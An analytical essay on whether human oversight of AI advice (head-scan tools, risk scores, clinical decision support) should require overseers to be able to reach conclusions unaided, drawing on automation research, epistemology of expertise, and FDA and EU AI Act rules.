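# Judging Human Oversight of AI Advice by What the Human Could Conclude Unaided

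## Human oversight of AI advice and the demand for unaided ability

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that a person monitors what an AI system produces and steps in when the output is wrong or harmful. Lawmakers and companies rely on it heavily. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires it for high-risk systems, and Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) quotes OpenAI assuring users of its agent software that "you're always in control" because the software requests permission before doing anything of consequence. In many settings, the AI only gives advice (a recommendation, diagnosis, score or answer) to a human overseer, who makes the final decision and can accept, change or reject the advice.

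*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a hospital tool that analyses head CT scans, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of bleeding. Suppose the tool rates a scan as clear and a doctor has to confirm the result. An experienced radiologist studies the scan, finds no bleed and clicks "confirm". In another hospital, an emergency doctor who has never learned to read head scans without the tool gets the same result and also clicks "confirm". The two patient records look identical. But if the tool has missed a small bleed, the radiologist may well see it, while the emergency doctor almost certainly will not, however careful he is.

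One proposed standard would count only the radiologist's approval as oversight, because only she could have reached the conclusion without the AI's advice. "Counterfactual independence" is a descriptive label for that property, not an established term of law or science. It differs from counterfactual influence, which means that the final decision would have been different if the overseer had judged differently. The standard depends on the overseer's unaided ability, meaning how accurately she decides a given kind of case without the AI but with her other usual tools. The radiologist, for example, would still have her earlier scans, the patient's history and her reference books.

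Overseers who can judge a case unaided may not use that ability. Anchoring is the influence of a value or answer seen first on a person's later judgement. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, describe a judge who sees a high risk score for reoffending alongside the case file. The judge becomes more likely to rate the defendant as high-risk and notices mainly the evidence that fits the score. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, as when a pilot follows a faulty prompt and never looks at the instrument that contradicts it. Overseers with automation bias hardly work through the case, whereas anchored overseers still do, but in a biased way. Sterz and colleagues add that automation bias is most likely when a system is reliable, because it is then rational for people to attend to other tasks.

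Deskilling, the loss of unaided ability after a period of working with an AI, happens more slowly. Researchers have looked for it in doctors who perform colonoscopies with AI assistance. An independent second opinion is a judgement on the same case formed without knowledge of the first. A second radiologist gives one if she reads the scan before opening her colleague's report. If she opens the report first, she is reviewing her colleague's judgement, which has already become an anchor for her own.

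### The standard and its origin in industrial automation

The clearest recent statement of the standard is *The oversight paradox*, which the World Economic Forum published in July 2026 with a notice that the views are the author's own. It argues that people stay competent to oversee a system by practising the work, which the AI now does for them. A lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts and writing none may become worse at noticing what a draft has left out. As the AI improves, people hand it more work and become less able to notice its mistakes. The paper concludes that organisations should stop asking whether a human is in the loop and ask "whether that human could still do the job without the AI", and whether anyone is maintaining that ability. Where the answer is no, it argues, oversight is a formality and no longer a safeguard.

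The article's evidence is weaker than its conclusion requires. It answers its own question with a no "in many cases today", but reports no measurement of overseers who once could do the work and now cannot. Its most striking figure, an error rate of around 55 per cent among pilots in flight simulators, comes from scenarios in which the crew had the information needed to catch the error in front of them. The figure therefore reflects automation bias in people who had the skill. On deskilling, the article cites the Economic Index of Anthropic, an AI developer, for the finding that AI use concentrates in expert, fairly well-paid work, but it acknowledges that Anthropic declines to predict deskilling from this.

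Its remedies also differ in what they require. The first is regular practice without the system, as pilots must fly without autopilot, and this follows directly from the standard. Another is a "demonstrated ability to override the system", which the emergency doctor might satisfy by pressing the other button. *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* (2026), a World Economic Forum article from the month before, recommends a stricter test, in which company boards check that the overseer can "out-think the system when it matters". Once the AI does the job better than the overseer, being able to out-think it is very different from being able to do the job without it.

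Both demands go back to *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. She wrote about chemical plants and flight decks where automatic controls had taken over the routine work, leaving the operator to monitor them and take over when something went wrong. She argued that skills fade without use, so a once expert operator who has spent years monitoring may now be an inexperienced one. Such an operator can make the process swing around its target, and then cannot tell whether the fault or his own clumsy corrections caused the swings. Knowledge suffers too, because people retrieve it efficiently only if they use it often, and build it only by acting and seeing the results. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that later generations could not be expected to have those skills. The emergency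 doctor who learned on the tool is part of such a later generation.

The same paper makes a second argument, which does not depend on skills fading. Designers install the automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is working, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task". If a computer decides faster, weighs more dimensions and uses more exact criteria, nobody can check its decisions in real time, and the operator can only judge at some higher level whether they look acceptable. And if the computer is there because human judgement was not good enough, the operator has no sound basis for choosing between the two when they disagree.

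The distinction matters for anyone who adopts the standard, because practice can fix only the first problem, fading skill. Bainbridge proposed a short period of hands-on control in every shift, with simulator training as the fallback, and remarked that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training. But practice cannot make an operator better than a machine that was better to begin with. *The oversight paradox* relies on the fading argument, yet some of its figures support the other argument. On GPQA, a set of doctoral-level science questions, human experts answer about 65 per cent correctly and the leading model of 2026 about 94 per cent. The models overtook the experts without the experts getting worse at the questions.

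Bainbridge also cited an experiment in which computer assistance made performance worse, because the operator still made every decision and had to check the computer as well. An overseer who fully exercises unaided ability on every case likewise does the whole job in addition to checking the advice.

Her argument was about people who take over a running process. Approving a diagnosis is a narrower task, so the argument applies to it by analogy. Researchers continue to find the analogy apt. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in a position paper, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, that extended use of AI systems degrades the capacities that oversight requires, and that oversight falls almost entirely to users who lack the means to do it. They want developers and employers to build in support for critical judgement and to counteract the loss of skill.

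### A rival account: four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and they define effective oversight by what a person needs to do that. They give four conditions, each necessary and together sufficient, without asking what the overseer could do alone.

The first is causal power, which means that the overseer can make a real difference to the system or its effects. She lacks it if the stop button is broken or if her organisation ignores objections by default. The second is epistemic access, which means that she knows enough about the situation, including the risk and which action would reduce it. The third is self-control, the ability to decide on a course of action and carry it out, which exhaustion or a very dull job can prevent. The fourth is fitting intentions, which means that she actually wants to reduce the risk. A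 racist who overrides an admissions system to push down applicants of colour has the other three but lacks this one. Sterz and colleagues treat all this as a matter of degree, and call an overseer effective when she is effective enough for the context.

They deliberately leave competence out of the definition. In their view, a competent person is more likely to gain and keep epistemic access and to use her power well, so competence helps bring about the conditions without being one of them. This exclusion matters in the case of the two doctors, who both have the override button, are awake, and want the patient to live, but differ in epistemic access. The two accounts disagree about whether the emergency doctor could get enough of that access without learning to read scans.

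Sterz and colleagues name several possible routes: explanations of the output, a filter that selects which outputs need review, and training on the system's typical errors. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) similarly divides overseers into domain experts, who can judge whether an output is accurate, and oversight experts, who are trained to detect AI failures. It would thus allow an overseer whom counterfactual independence excludes. Gaube and colleagues divide the work among several people, so that a senior radiologist audits diagnoses while a safety officer watches for decline in the tool's performance. The hospital might then have the ability even if the doctor using the tool lacks it.

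Still, the accounts are closer than the definitions suggest. Sterz and colleagues concede that an overseer without the necessary competence is unlikely to be effective, "if they even can be effective at all". That seems right for head scans, because a doctor who cannot recognise a bleed has little basis for disputing a high-confidence score. Counterfactual independence is best understood as one demanding way of securing epistemic access, and it does not cover the other requirements of oversight. A radiologist with perfect unaided ability but no authority to change the report is not overseeing anything. Ability also does not help with what the overseer never sees. Tony Bader, a technology executive, describes in the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026) a recruiter who approves a shortlist that an AI has already ranked and filtered. Even a recruiter who judges candidates very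 well will miss a good one whom the AI dropped.

### What oversight policies ask, and whether people can do it

Governments wrote human oversight into their rules before anyone had settled these questions. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, sorted 41 policy documents from around the world by what they require of the human. The documents include laws, bills, official guidance, court rulings and manuals for risk-scoring tools. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. Fourteen require that the human keep discretion to depart from the algorithm. The remaining seven require "meaningful" human input, and although none defines it precisely, they indicate that the reviewer should have the competence and authority to disagree, understand how the algorithm works, and weigh all the relevant information rather than depend on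 the algorithm. The last of these conditions is the closest to counterfactual independence.

Green then compared each demand with research on how people behave, and concluded that the vast majority of it shows people cannot do what the policies require. A person who rubber-stamps decisions can satisfy a rule against solely automated ones. Discretion does not reliably help either, because people are bad at telling when an algorithm is wrong. Police in London judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct at three times the true rate. American judges err in the opposite direction, often overriding recommendations to release defendants, and more harshly when the defendant is Black. Explanations can increase trust in wrong recommendations, and automation bias persists despite training and explicit instructions to verify. There are exceptions, and Green cites an evaluation in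 Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff caught many of an algorithm's errors. But the record of police officers and judges suggests that professional experience is not enough by itself.

Green concludes that such policies do harm because they lend legitimacy to faulty tools and shift the blame to the people using them. He cites the Austrian employment service, which promoted an algorithm for its objectivity and, when criticised, called it only a "second opinion". (It would be one only if the caseworker and the algorithm had judged separately.) In place of individual oversight, Green proposes that an agency justify in writing its use of an algorithm, show evidence that the planned human oversight works, and obtain public approval before using it.

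Green also raises an objection that any counterfactual standard must answer. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a tool that scores the risk of reoffending, and upheld the sentence partly because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that there is no reason to use a tool that may only inform outcomes the judge would have reached anyway, and that a tool can improve sentences only by changing some of them. This is a strong objection to a rule that the outcome must be the same without the tool, but it doesn't apply to a rule that the judge must be able to decide alone, since such a judge may still learn something from a score.

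A person who can judge cases well unaided may still lower accuracy by overriding an AI that is right more often. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* gives the example of a diagnostic tool that is right in 90 per cent of cases and doctors who are right in 80. If 100 patients each need a yes-or-no diagnosis, and a doctor's mistakes are unrelated to the tool's, she will be right about 8 of the 10 patients the tool gets wrong, but wrong about 18 of the 90 it gets right. Overriding the tool in all 26 disagreements would lower accuracy from 90 per cent to 80. Her unaided ability could correct 8 of the tool's mistakes, provided that she can tell those 8 disagreements from the other 18. In-Mind reports that people find this hard, and that human involvement tends to lower accuracy when the AI is more accurate than the human.

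### Questions to settle, in order

Deciding whether to adopt the standard, or applying it to a particular use of AI advice, means answering a series of questions in which each answer affects the next.

1. What exactly must the overseer be able to do without the AI, and does it have to be this overseer or can it be someone else in the organisation?
2. Does the law that governs the decision require that ability, or something weaker or simply different?
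3. At what point does the overseer see the advice, and what has she already looked at and decided by then?
4. If she forms her own judgement first, what happens when it conflicts with the AI's?
5. How accurately does she decide such cases alone, and what test would show it?
6. Will she still have that ability after a year or five of working with the AI, and whose job is it to maintain it?
7. What should the organisation do if the AI's advice is better than anything she, or any other person, could have produced?

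## Three readings of the standard and what each demands

A hospital that adopted counterfactual independence would have to specify what the overseer must be able to do without the AI, because "could have reached the conclusion" can mean at least three things. Let H0 be the judgement an overseer forms on a case without the AI's advice, and H1 her judgement on the same case with it. When the radiologist confirms a clear head scan, H1 is "no bleed", and H0 is whatever she would have concluded without the tool.

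The ability reading requires the overseer to decide this kind of case well enough alone that H0 is correct in some stated share of such cases, perhaps 75 per cent of head scans with a suspected bleed. She can meet this requirement even if she would have got today's scan wrong on her own. The World Economic Forum article's question, whether the human could still do the job without the AI, concerns this kind of ability.

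The same-conclusion reading concerns one overseer and one case, and requires that H0 equal H1. The radiologist passes if they would have called this particular scan clear without the tool. The conclusion need not be correct, so an overseer who would have made the same mistake as the tool also passes.

The procedure reading requires the overseer to record H0 before she sees the advice. H0 may be wrong, and H1 may differ from it. An overseer who knows nothing about head scans can comply by guessing.

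Oversight rules sometimes combine these demands. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on using generative models to build, defend and test software, lists ability and procedure as separate conditions of effective review. The reviewer must be able to do the task unaided and must keep in practice. The indicator for this is the share of planted faults she catches alone. She must also record a judgement before she sees the machine's recommendation. The indicators for this are the proportion of decisions with such a record and how often she disagrees with the machine. Both conditions are needed because a reviewer may have the skill but never use it, or may record judgements diligently without having the skill.

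### Ability and influence

None of the three readings guarantees that the overseer's judgement has any effect. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, sorts overseers by whether they have counterfactual influence, meaning that their involvement could have changed the AI system's initial output. Doctors and judges who receive AI advice usually have this influence, and he calls them first-degree overseers. Auditors and appeal bodies are second-degree overseers, who can only correct a decision after the system has produced it. The same test can be applied to the final decision instead of the initial output by asking whether a different H1 would have changed that decision.

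Laux treats lack of competence as a separate problem, which can affect either kind of overseer. Ability and influence can therefore occur in any combination:

| | Her judgement can change the decision | Her judgement cannot change the decision |
|---|---|---|
| **Decides such cases well alone** | A radiologist who can amend the report | A skilled pilot whose flight system overrides her input |
| **Does not decide them well alone** | An emergency doctor who confirms or rejects a scan he cannot read | A new clerk who has to pass on every automatic card refusal |

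The pilot example comes from Laux's discussion of "hard automation", in which some aircraft manufacturers let the flight system overrule the crew to prevent human error. The pilot's H0 may be excellent, but it does not affect the outcome. The emergency doctor is in the opposite position. He would meet a standard based only on influence, because the patient's treatment depends on which button he presses.

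Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, have since refined the distinction. They call a human's role constitutive if the process cannot produce a decision without her, and corrective if the process runs by itself and she can step in. Separately, they ask how she forms her judgement. A judge who reads a reoffending score could in principle reach the same view by independent means. A surgeon using an augmented-reality display that draws tissue boundaries onto her view could not form the same judgement without it. Both have constitutive roles, since nothing happens until they act.

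Their test comes close to counterfactual independence, but it concerns whether a judgement with the same content is possible without the system. It sets no level of accuracy, so a bad judge can pass it as easily as a good one. They also warn that effective oversight requires some ability to assess the system independently, and that relying on the system's own way of representing the case erodes this ability.

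A human can be formally part of a process and still contribute almost nothing to it. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) makes this precise using the oracle machine from the theory of computation, a program that at certain points sends a question to an outside source, the oracle, and continues with the answer. Here the human is the oracle. A question counts as a "real query" only if the program can continue in different ways depending on the answer, and more than one final output is still possible.

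They distinguish three set-ups by the number of real queries the program puts to the human. With none, the human can only let the program finish or stop it, which they call trivial monitoring. The output for each input is already fixed (the program computes a total function), as when a route planner offers a driver one route to accept or reject. With exactly one real query, whose answer becomes the output, the set-up is an endpoint action, which corresponds to a many-one reduction. An example is the driver choosing between the fastest, the cheapest and the most reliable route. With more than one query, and no limit fixed in advance, it is an involved interaction, which corresponds to a Turing reduction. For example, the driver types that she wants to visit her brother, and the planner asks when, with whom and with what luggage before suggesting the train.

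By this measure, a scan tool whose only buttons are "confirm" and "cancel" gives the doctor a trivial role, because stopping the program does not count as an output. Baum and Laux would call the same doctor constitutive if his confirmation is mandatory, even if it has become routine. Anyone who tests for influence therefore has to decide whether the power to block is enough. For a head scan it probably is, as long as cancelled results go to someone who can read them.

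Even a real query may be worthless, because a program can ask the human what 1 + 1 is, or ask for a genuine judgement and then ignore it. Chiodo and colleagues conclude that it is easy to show that a human is in the loop but much harder to show how much she will be asked to do. Their classification also depends only on the program. The label would be the same whether an expert or someone tossing a coin answered the questions, so inspecting the software cannot establish that its overseer has any ability.

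### A thousand cases

Suppose an overseer and an AI judge the same 1,000 cases, each with two possible answers. Working alone, the overseer is right in 75 per cent of cases and the AI in 90 per cent. Their errors are independent, so she is just as likely to be wrong when the AI is wrong as when it is right.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Overseer right alone** | 675 | 75 |
| **Overseer wrong alone** | 225 | 25 |

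Under the same-conclusion reading, she must reach the conclusion she would have reached without the AI. She therefore gets 750 cases right, 150 fewer than the AI alone. The rule forbids her to accept the AI's answer in the 225 cases where only the AI is right, which are the only cases where it could improve her decisions. The 25 cases in which both are wrong also satisfy the rule. These figures illustrate Green's objection to the reasoning in *State v. Loomis*, which seems decisive against using this reading as a general rule.

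The ability reading allows her to learn from the AI in the 225. But it also allows her to accept everything, in which case 900 decisions are right and her skill has contributed nothing. Oversight earns its keep in the 75 cases where she is right and the AI is wrong. If she overrides the AI in a share c of those 75, and wrongly overrides it in a share w of the 225, the number of correct decisions is

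900 + 75c − 225w.

She improves on the AI only if c is more than three times w. If she makes 80 per cent of the useful overrides and 20 per cent of the harmful ones, the total is 915. If she makes only 60 per cent of the useful ones, the total falls back to 900. Her unaided accuracy is 75 per cent in both cases, but her discrimination, meaning how well she tells correct advice from incorrect, differs.

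The procedure reading does not improve any decision by itself, but with H0 on record, the hospital can pick out the 300 disagreements and send them to someone else. The hospital cannot tell from the record which 75 of them are the AI's mistakes, and the 25 shared errors appear there as agreements.

Assuming independent errors is optimistic, because a faint bleed is hard for everyone to see. Suppose the overseer is still right in 750 cases, but in only 30 of the 100 that the AI gets wrong. Both are then right in 720 cases, only the AI in 180, only the overseer in 30 and neither in 70. She would get the same mark as before on an examination of ordinary cases, although she could now catch less than half as many of the AI's errors. Her accuracy on the cases the AI gets wrong matters most for catching errors.

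In *The Value of Independence between Experts*, Wright (2024) distinguishes deciding autonomously from having a different perspective, and argues that both make a mistaken consensus less likely by allowing more varied critical viewpoints. A doctor who learned to read scans from the tool's markings may decide by himself and still miss the bleeds that the tool misses.

### What nobody can observe, and what "unaided" includes

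An auditor can check whether an overseer recorded H0 first, but not whether it equals the H1 she would normally have formed, because one person cannot judge the same case fresh twice. Once she has seen that the tool gives a 2 per cent probability of bleeding, anything she reports as H0 is a guess about what she would have concluded without seeing it. The assurance in *Loomis* that the sentence would have been the same without the score was also such a guess, since nobody had observed the judge sentencing that defendant without it.

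Recording H0 before showing the advice yields a real H0 but loses the H1 of ordinary use, because a person who has already committed to an answer may treat the advice differently from one who sees it immediately. Showing a radiologist the same scan again a month later does not help much, because she may remember it or have learned something in the meantime. Having a colleague read the scan measures the colleague's judgment instead of hers. H0 can also vary, since the same radiologist may call a faint shadow a bleed on Monday and dismiss it on Friday. Researchers can estimate H0 for groups of overseers and cases, but they cannot tell from an average what this radiologist would have said about this scan.

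"Unaided" also means little until someone states what the overseer may use and how long she has. Besides her usual scans, notes and books, a radiologist may call a colleague, and her search engine may return text written by another AI. A doctor who can find a bleed in ten minutes may miss it in thirty seconds. A usable rule would specify something like "with earlier scans, the history, reference works and one colleague, within ten minutes, and with all image-analysis software off". If the rule didn't allow the colleague, some hospitals would have had no able overseer even before they started using AI.

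Turning off the software may not remove its influence. Baum and Laux describe an intensive-care clinician whose long work with an early-warning system has reshaped her understanding of dangerous patient trajectories. She still sees risk in the system's terms even when she overrides it, so her H0 reflects several years of alerts even if she forms it without seeing today's. A hospital can test whether her judgment is independent of today's alert. It could test for the long-term influence only by comparing her with clinicians who have never used the system, and they will become harder to find.

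### Catching errors, answering for them and taking over

The usual argument for the standard is that only someone who can do the work will notice when the AI has done it badly. The thousand cases show that ability is not enough, since an able overseer may accept everything. Ability is not always necessary either. Chiodo and colleagues observe that if the human must correct the output, she effectively has to be as capable as the AI at the task, but if she can abort it, she only has to recognise an error. For example, a clerk who reads no Japanese can recognise an error in a contract's translation if the original has ten clauses and the translation has nine.

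Such checks catch errors that leave an outward sign. A missed bleed on a head scan usually leaves none, so the argument for requiring unaided ability is strong in that case. An organisation could start by listing the errors it fears most and asking which ones an overseer could notice without being able to do the task. The answer will differ between translation and radiology, and perhaps between two uses of the same tool.

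A second argument, based on accountability, is that whoever signs should be able to judge, since it seems unfair to hold a person responsible for an approval she had no means of assessing. But those means need not include unaided ability. Sterz and colleagues argue that three of their four conditions (causal power, epistemic access and self-control) are together sufficient for moral responsibility, and none of the three is unaided ability.

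Ability does not protect people from unfair blame either. Chiodo and colleagues discuss a March 2018 crash in which an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian. An employee, who could presumably drive, sat at the wheel to take over if necessary. The system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but misclassified her for most of that time. It first warned the employee 0.2 seconds before impact, which is roughly human reaction time. The employee had been looking down, allegedly at a phone, and took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact. The employee faced criminal and civil liability, and Uber faced none. A certificate of unaided driving ability would not have given the employee more time, and might have made it easier to blame a person for a badly designed system. Accountability is a better argument for giving overseers time, information and real influence than for the ability reading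 alone.

The resilience argument, which concerns what happens when the AI is unavailable, supports ability most directly. Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding ways in which oversight can reduce harm: taking over when the AI fails or reaches its limits, detecting its errors, and working with it to achieve better results than either could alone. Their examples of failure include power cuts, hostile attacks and a gradual decline in the model's performance. In a takeover, H0 becomes the decision, so the overseer would get 750 of the thousand cases right instead of 900. If the overseer had no unaided ability, accuracy would be little better than chance.

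Even so, resilience does not require the person who approves each result to be the one who takes over. A hospital could send every scan to on-call radiologists while the tool is down. It would need enough radiologists, because a doctor who confirms 200 results a day with the tool may manage only 40 without it. Patients and business clients have little way to check that such a reserve exists. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) says that a regulator can verify the power to override no better than a client can, and concludes that for now contracts, if anything, settle whether the human fallback is real.

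### Relying on experts one could not replace

But people routinely rely on experts whose work they could not do. Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that being rational sometimes consists in deferring to an authority and uncritically accepting what one is told (quoted in Alves and Posselt, *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*). If a patient may reasonably trust a surgeon, it is hard to see why a doctor may not trust a tool that is better than he is.

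Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, agrees that novices can justifiably trust experts but denies that their trust has to be blind. A novice usually lacks the expert's reasons for a conclusion but may still have reasons to think they are good, such as the expert's past record, her lack of a financial interest or the agreement of other experts. People can sometimes check an expert's record even if they could never have produced the answers themselves. Few people can calculate whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether a prediction was right. Similarly, an emergency doctor can learn from later operations and scans how often the tool missed a bleed.

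This is a good argument for deferring to a reliable AI, but deferring to an AI is different from overseeing it. A patient who trusts her surgeon acts reasonably, but she is not a check on the surgeon. A hospital that counts the emergency doctor's approval as a safeguard is claiming that a result he has signed is more likely to be correct than one he hasn't. Goldman's paper contains a precise test of that claim.

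He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Should a listener be more confident in a claim because a follower agrees with it? Goldman answers with Bayes' rule, which governs how evidence should change a degree of belief. Once the listener knows the guru's opinion, the follower's agreement should multiply the odds that the claim is true by

P(follower agrees, given that the guru believes it and it is true) ÷ P(follower agrees, given that the guru believes it and it is false).

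A blind follower agrees in both cases, so the ratio is 1 and the odds do not change. The same holds for a follower who agrees 80 per cent of the time regardless of the truth. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". A follower's agreement raises the odds only if the follower is more likely to agree when the guru is right than when the guru is wrong.

In the thousand cases, the test measures how much an overseer's approval raises the probability that the AI's answer is correct. The overseer who made 80 per cent of the useful overrides and 20 per cent of the harmful ones approves 855 of the AI's 900 correct answers and 40 of its 100 wrong ones, a ratio of 0.95 to 0.40. Her approval raises the probability from 90 per cent to about 95.5 per cent. An overseer who approves everything leaves it at 90 per cent, however well she could have judged alone.

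Goldman describes two ways to avoid being a mere reflector. One is to reach a conclusion without relying on the expert, as when two witnesses see the same crime from different windows. An overseer who records H0 first is attempting this. The other is to listen to the expert's reasons, look for objections the expert never considered, and agree only when those objections fail. An overseer who does this never forms an H0 and so breaks the procedure rule, but her agreement is still evidence because she would have noticed some of the errors.

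The philosopher Jennifer Lackey gave a more radical reply in 2013, which Barnett sets out and then answers in *Belief Dependence*. Lackey rejects the general principle that an opinion wholly dependent on another adds no support. Suppose that Chad copies Beth's answer in a logic exam. If he checked the answer first, it is more likely to be right than an unchecked one. If he checked only that Beth is good at logic, his copying is still some evidence that she is. In both cases Chad depends on Beth autonomously, using his own judgement about whether to rely on her. If he would have copied anything at all, Lackey agrees that his answer adds no support, but she attributes this to his irrationality, which means that he is no longer Beth's equal as a thinker and the principle, which was about equals, does not apply.

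Lackey's distinction helps the emergency doctor less than it may seem to. A doctor who studies the tool's record before agreeing to use it has done something valuable, and a hospital that knew nothing about the tool should take note of his decision. But if he vets the source once and then approves a thousand results because the source is good, he is as likely to approve a wrong result as a right one, and his approvals add no information about the individual scans. To catch errors, he would have to do what Chad does when he checks the answer itself, though he could use the AI's help. Alves and Posselt report Lackey's example of two experts who rely on the same new book, where each still adds support by applying her own expertise to its claims.

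Barnett defends the original principle by defining one opinion as completely dependent on another if anyone who learns the second can predict the first with certainty. He gives an example in which nobody copies anyone. Millions of people judge a chicken's sex by its strut, one woman judges by its head movements, and both methods are right 90 per cent of the time. If the millions say male and she says female, an onlooker who knows that nobody ever misapplies either method should regard the two answers as equally likely. Each of the millions judged alone and could have recorded the judgement in advance, but once the onlooker knows one of their answers, the others add no evidence.

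The example counts against treating a prior record as proof of independence, because an overseer who uses the same cues as the AI is in effect one more person watching the strut. It also suggests a check that a hospital can run without knowing anyone's H0. If staff can predict with certainty, from the tool's output alone, that a radiologist will press "confirm", they learn nothing new about the scan from her signature, even if she reads scans very well when the tool is off.

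## What the law requires of the overseer

A radiologist who signs off on an AI's recommendation may satisfy the law even if her review adds nothing to the decision. The main legal tests in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom concern her competence, her authority to disagree and her access to the reasons for the recommendation. None of them requires proof that she could decide such cases alone, though some come closer to this than others. They also differ in whether the duty falls on her employer or on the company that made the software.

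### The American exemption for clinical decision support

In the United States, software that helps to diagnose or treat patients is normally a medical device, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates it. In December 2016 Congress exempted some software that advises clinicians. Two FDA officials, Faruq and Deoras (2026), list the four conditions for exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as a heart trace. It must work with medical information, such as symptoms, certain test results and published studies. It must support or provide recommendations to a health care professional. Its purpose must include enabling the professional to "independently review the basis" for a recommendation, so that she need not "rely primarily" on it when deciding about a patient.

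The head-scan tool fails the first condition because it analyses an image, so it is a device no matter how well the doctor reads scans. The fourth condition matters for software that works from records and studies. In guidance reissued on 29 January 2026, the FDA interprets this condition to mean that clinicians rely "on their own judgment". The FDA recommends that makers state who the software is for, list the patient data it uses, describe in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm, and tell the clinician when a patient's data are missing or unexpected. The guidance is not binding, and makers may meet the condition in other ways.

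Two of the FDA's examples are nearly the same product. One ranks approved chemotherapy drugs for a cancer patient, and the other ranks treatments for depression. Both use the patient's diagnosis and demographics to analyse outcomes in a database of clinical studies. Neither is for urgent use, and in both cases the FDA expects the clinician to have the time and training to assess the studies. The cancer software passes because it gives the oncologist the full study reports with a note on the strength of each, identifies the studies that best match the patient, explains the ranking and includes the warnings from the drug labels. The depression software fails, and is therefore a device, because it omits the full reports, the best-matching studies and the warnings.

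The FDA makes the same assumption about the clinician in both examples, so they differ only in disclosure. The FDA requires no evidence that the assumption is true. Some makers may have to do usability testing, but that would show whether their presentation of the basis works and reveal little about how well a clinician decides unaided. The exemption also depends on the software's intended use, so the cancer software does not become a device because an oncologist never opens a study report.

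The fourth condition comes closest to the ability reading, but reviewing a recommendation requires less ability than reaching it. Suppose the cancer software ranks six drugs on the basis of forty studies. An oncologist might read the five that best match her patient, notice that they all excluded people with kidney disease, which her patient has, and reject the top drug. She has reviewed the basis independently and caught an error, so by Goldman's test she is not a mere reflector, even though she might never have found the studies or produced the ranking herself.

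The FDA is stricter than the ability reading in one respect. It holds that software for urgent decisions cannot meet the fourth condition, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice and because automation bias increases under time pressure. Faruq and Deoras give the example of a tool that estimates a patient's future risk of cardiovascular events. The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against this tool, but the same tool would fail the fourth condition if it predicted an event within the next 24 hours. A tool that leaves a cardiologist only five minutes to decide would fail even if she could assess the patient well alone in an hour.

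The FDA is more lenient about the number of options. It generally expects software to offer a list of options, because a single instruction may replace the clinician's judgement. But if only one option is clinically appropriate, and the software meets the other conditions, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules. A product may therefore recommend just one antibiotic, leaving the clinician to confirm or reject it, much like the doctors with the head scan.

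When clinicians cannot review the basis for a software recommendation, the FDA regulates the software as a device. American law thus responds to a weak human check mainly by requiring closer scrutiny of the software. That may well be sensible, but it does not make the overseer better able to judge the recommendation.

### The EU AI Act

The oversight rules in the EU AI Act do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026, partly because the technical standards for complying with it were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the rules for high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. Recruitment and credit scoring belong to the first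 group and medical devices to the second, according to *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss. A hospital using the head-scan tool therefore has until August 2028 to comply. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one of the harmonised standards, on quality management.

Article 14 is addressed to the provider, the company that develops the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must supply a high-risk system in a way that enables overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand its capacities and limitations, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or override it, and stop the system safely.

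All five concern the system rather than the overseer's understanding of the case. The emergency doctor could meet all five and still be unable to say whether this scan shows a bleed. He may know that the tool tends to miss small bleeds and that he tends to trust it too much, read its probabilities correctly, and have a working override button. His power to override the tool gives him counterfactual influence, but Article 14(4) does not require counterfactual independence in any of the three senses.

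For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist, Article 14(5) adds a stronger rule. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This resembles the procedure reading, because each person has to make her own judgement. But the rule does not require either person to judge independently of the AI. Both may start from the match, and if it anchors both, they may make the same mistake.

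The example also shows that an overseer may be able to verify a conclusion she could not have reached alone. An officer can compare two photographs without software, but she could not have searched a watchlist of 50,000 faces while a crowd walked past. She would meet the standard of counterfactual independence if it covered only the comparison, but not if it covered the whole task. Anyone who adopts the standard has to specify which it covers.

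EU or national lawmakers can also lift the two-person rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. False matches can do great harm in these fields, and Green's example of the London police suggests that the check is needed there.

Article 26(2) is the provision of the Act that comes closest to the ability reading. It requires the deployer, the organisation using the system, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, a copy of the consolidated text, shows that the 2026 amendments did not change this wording.

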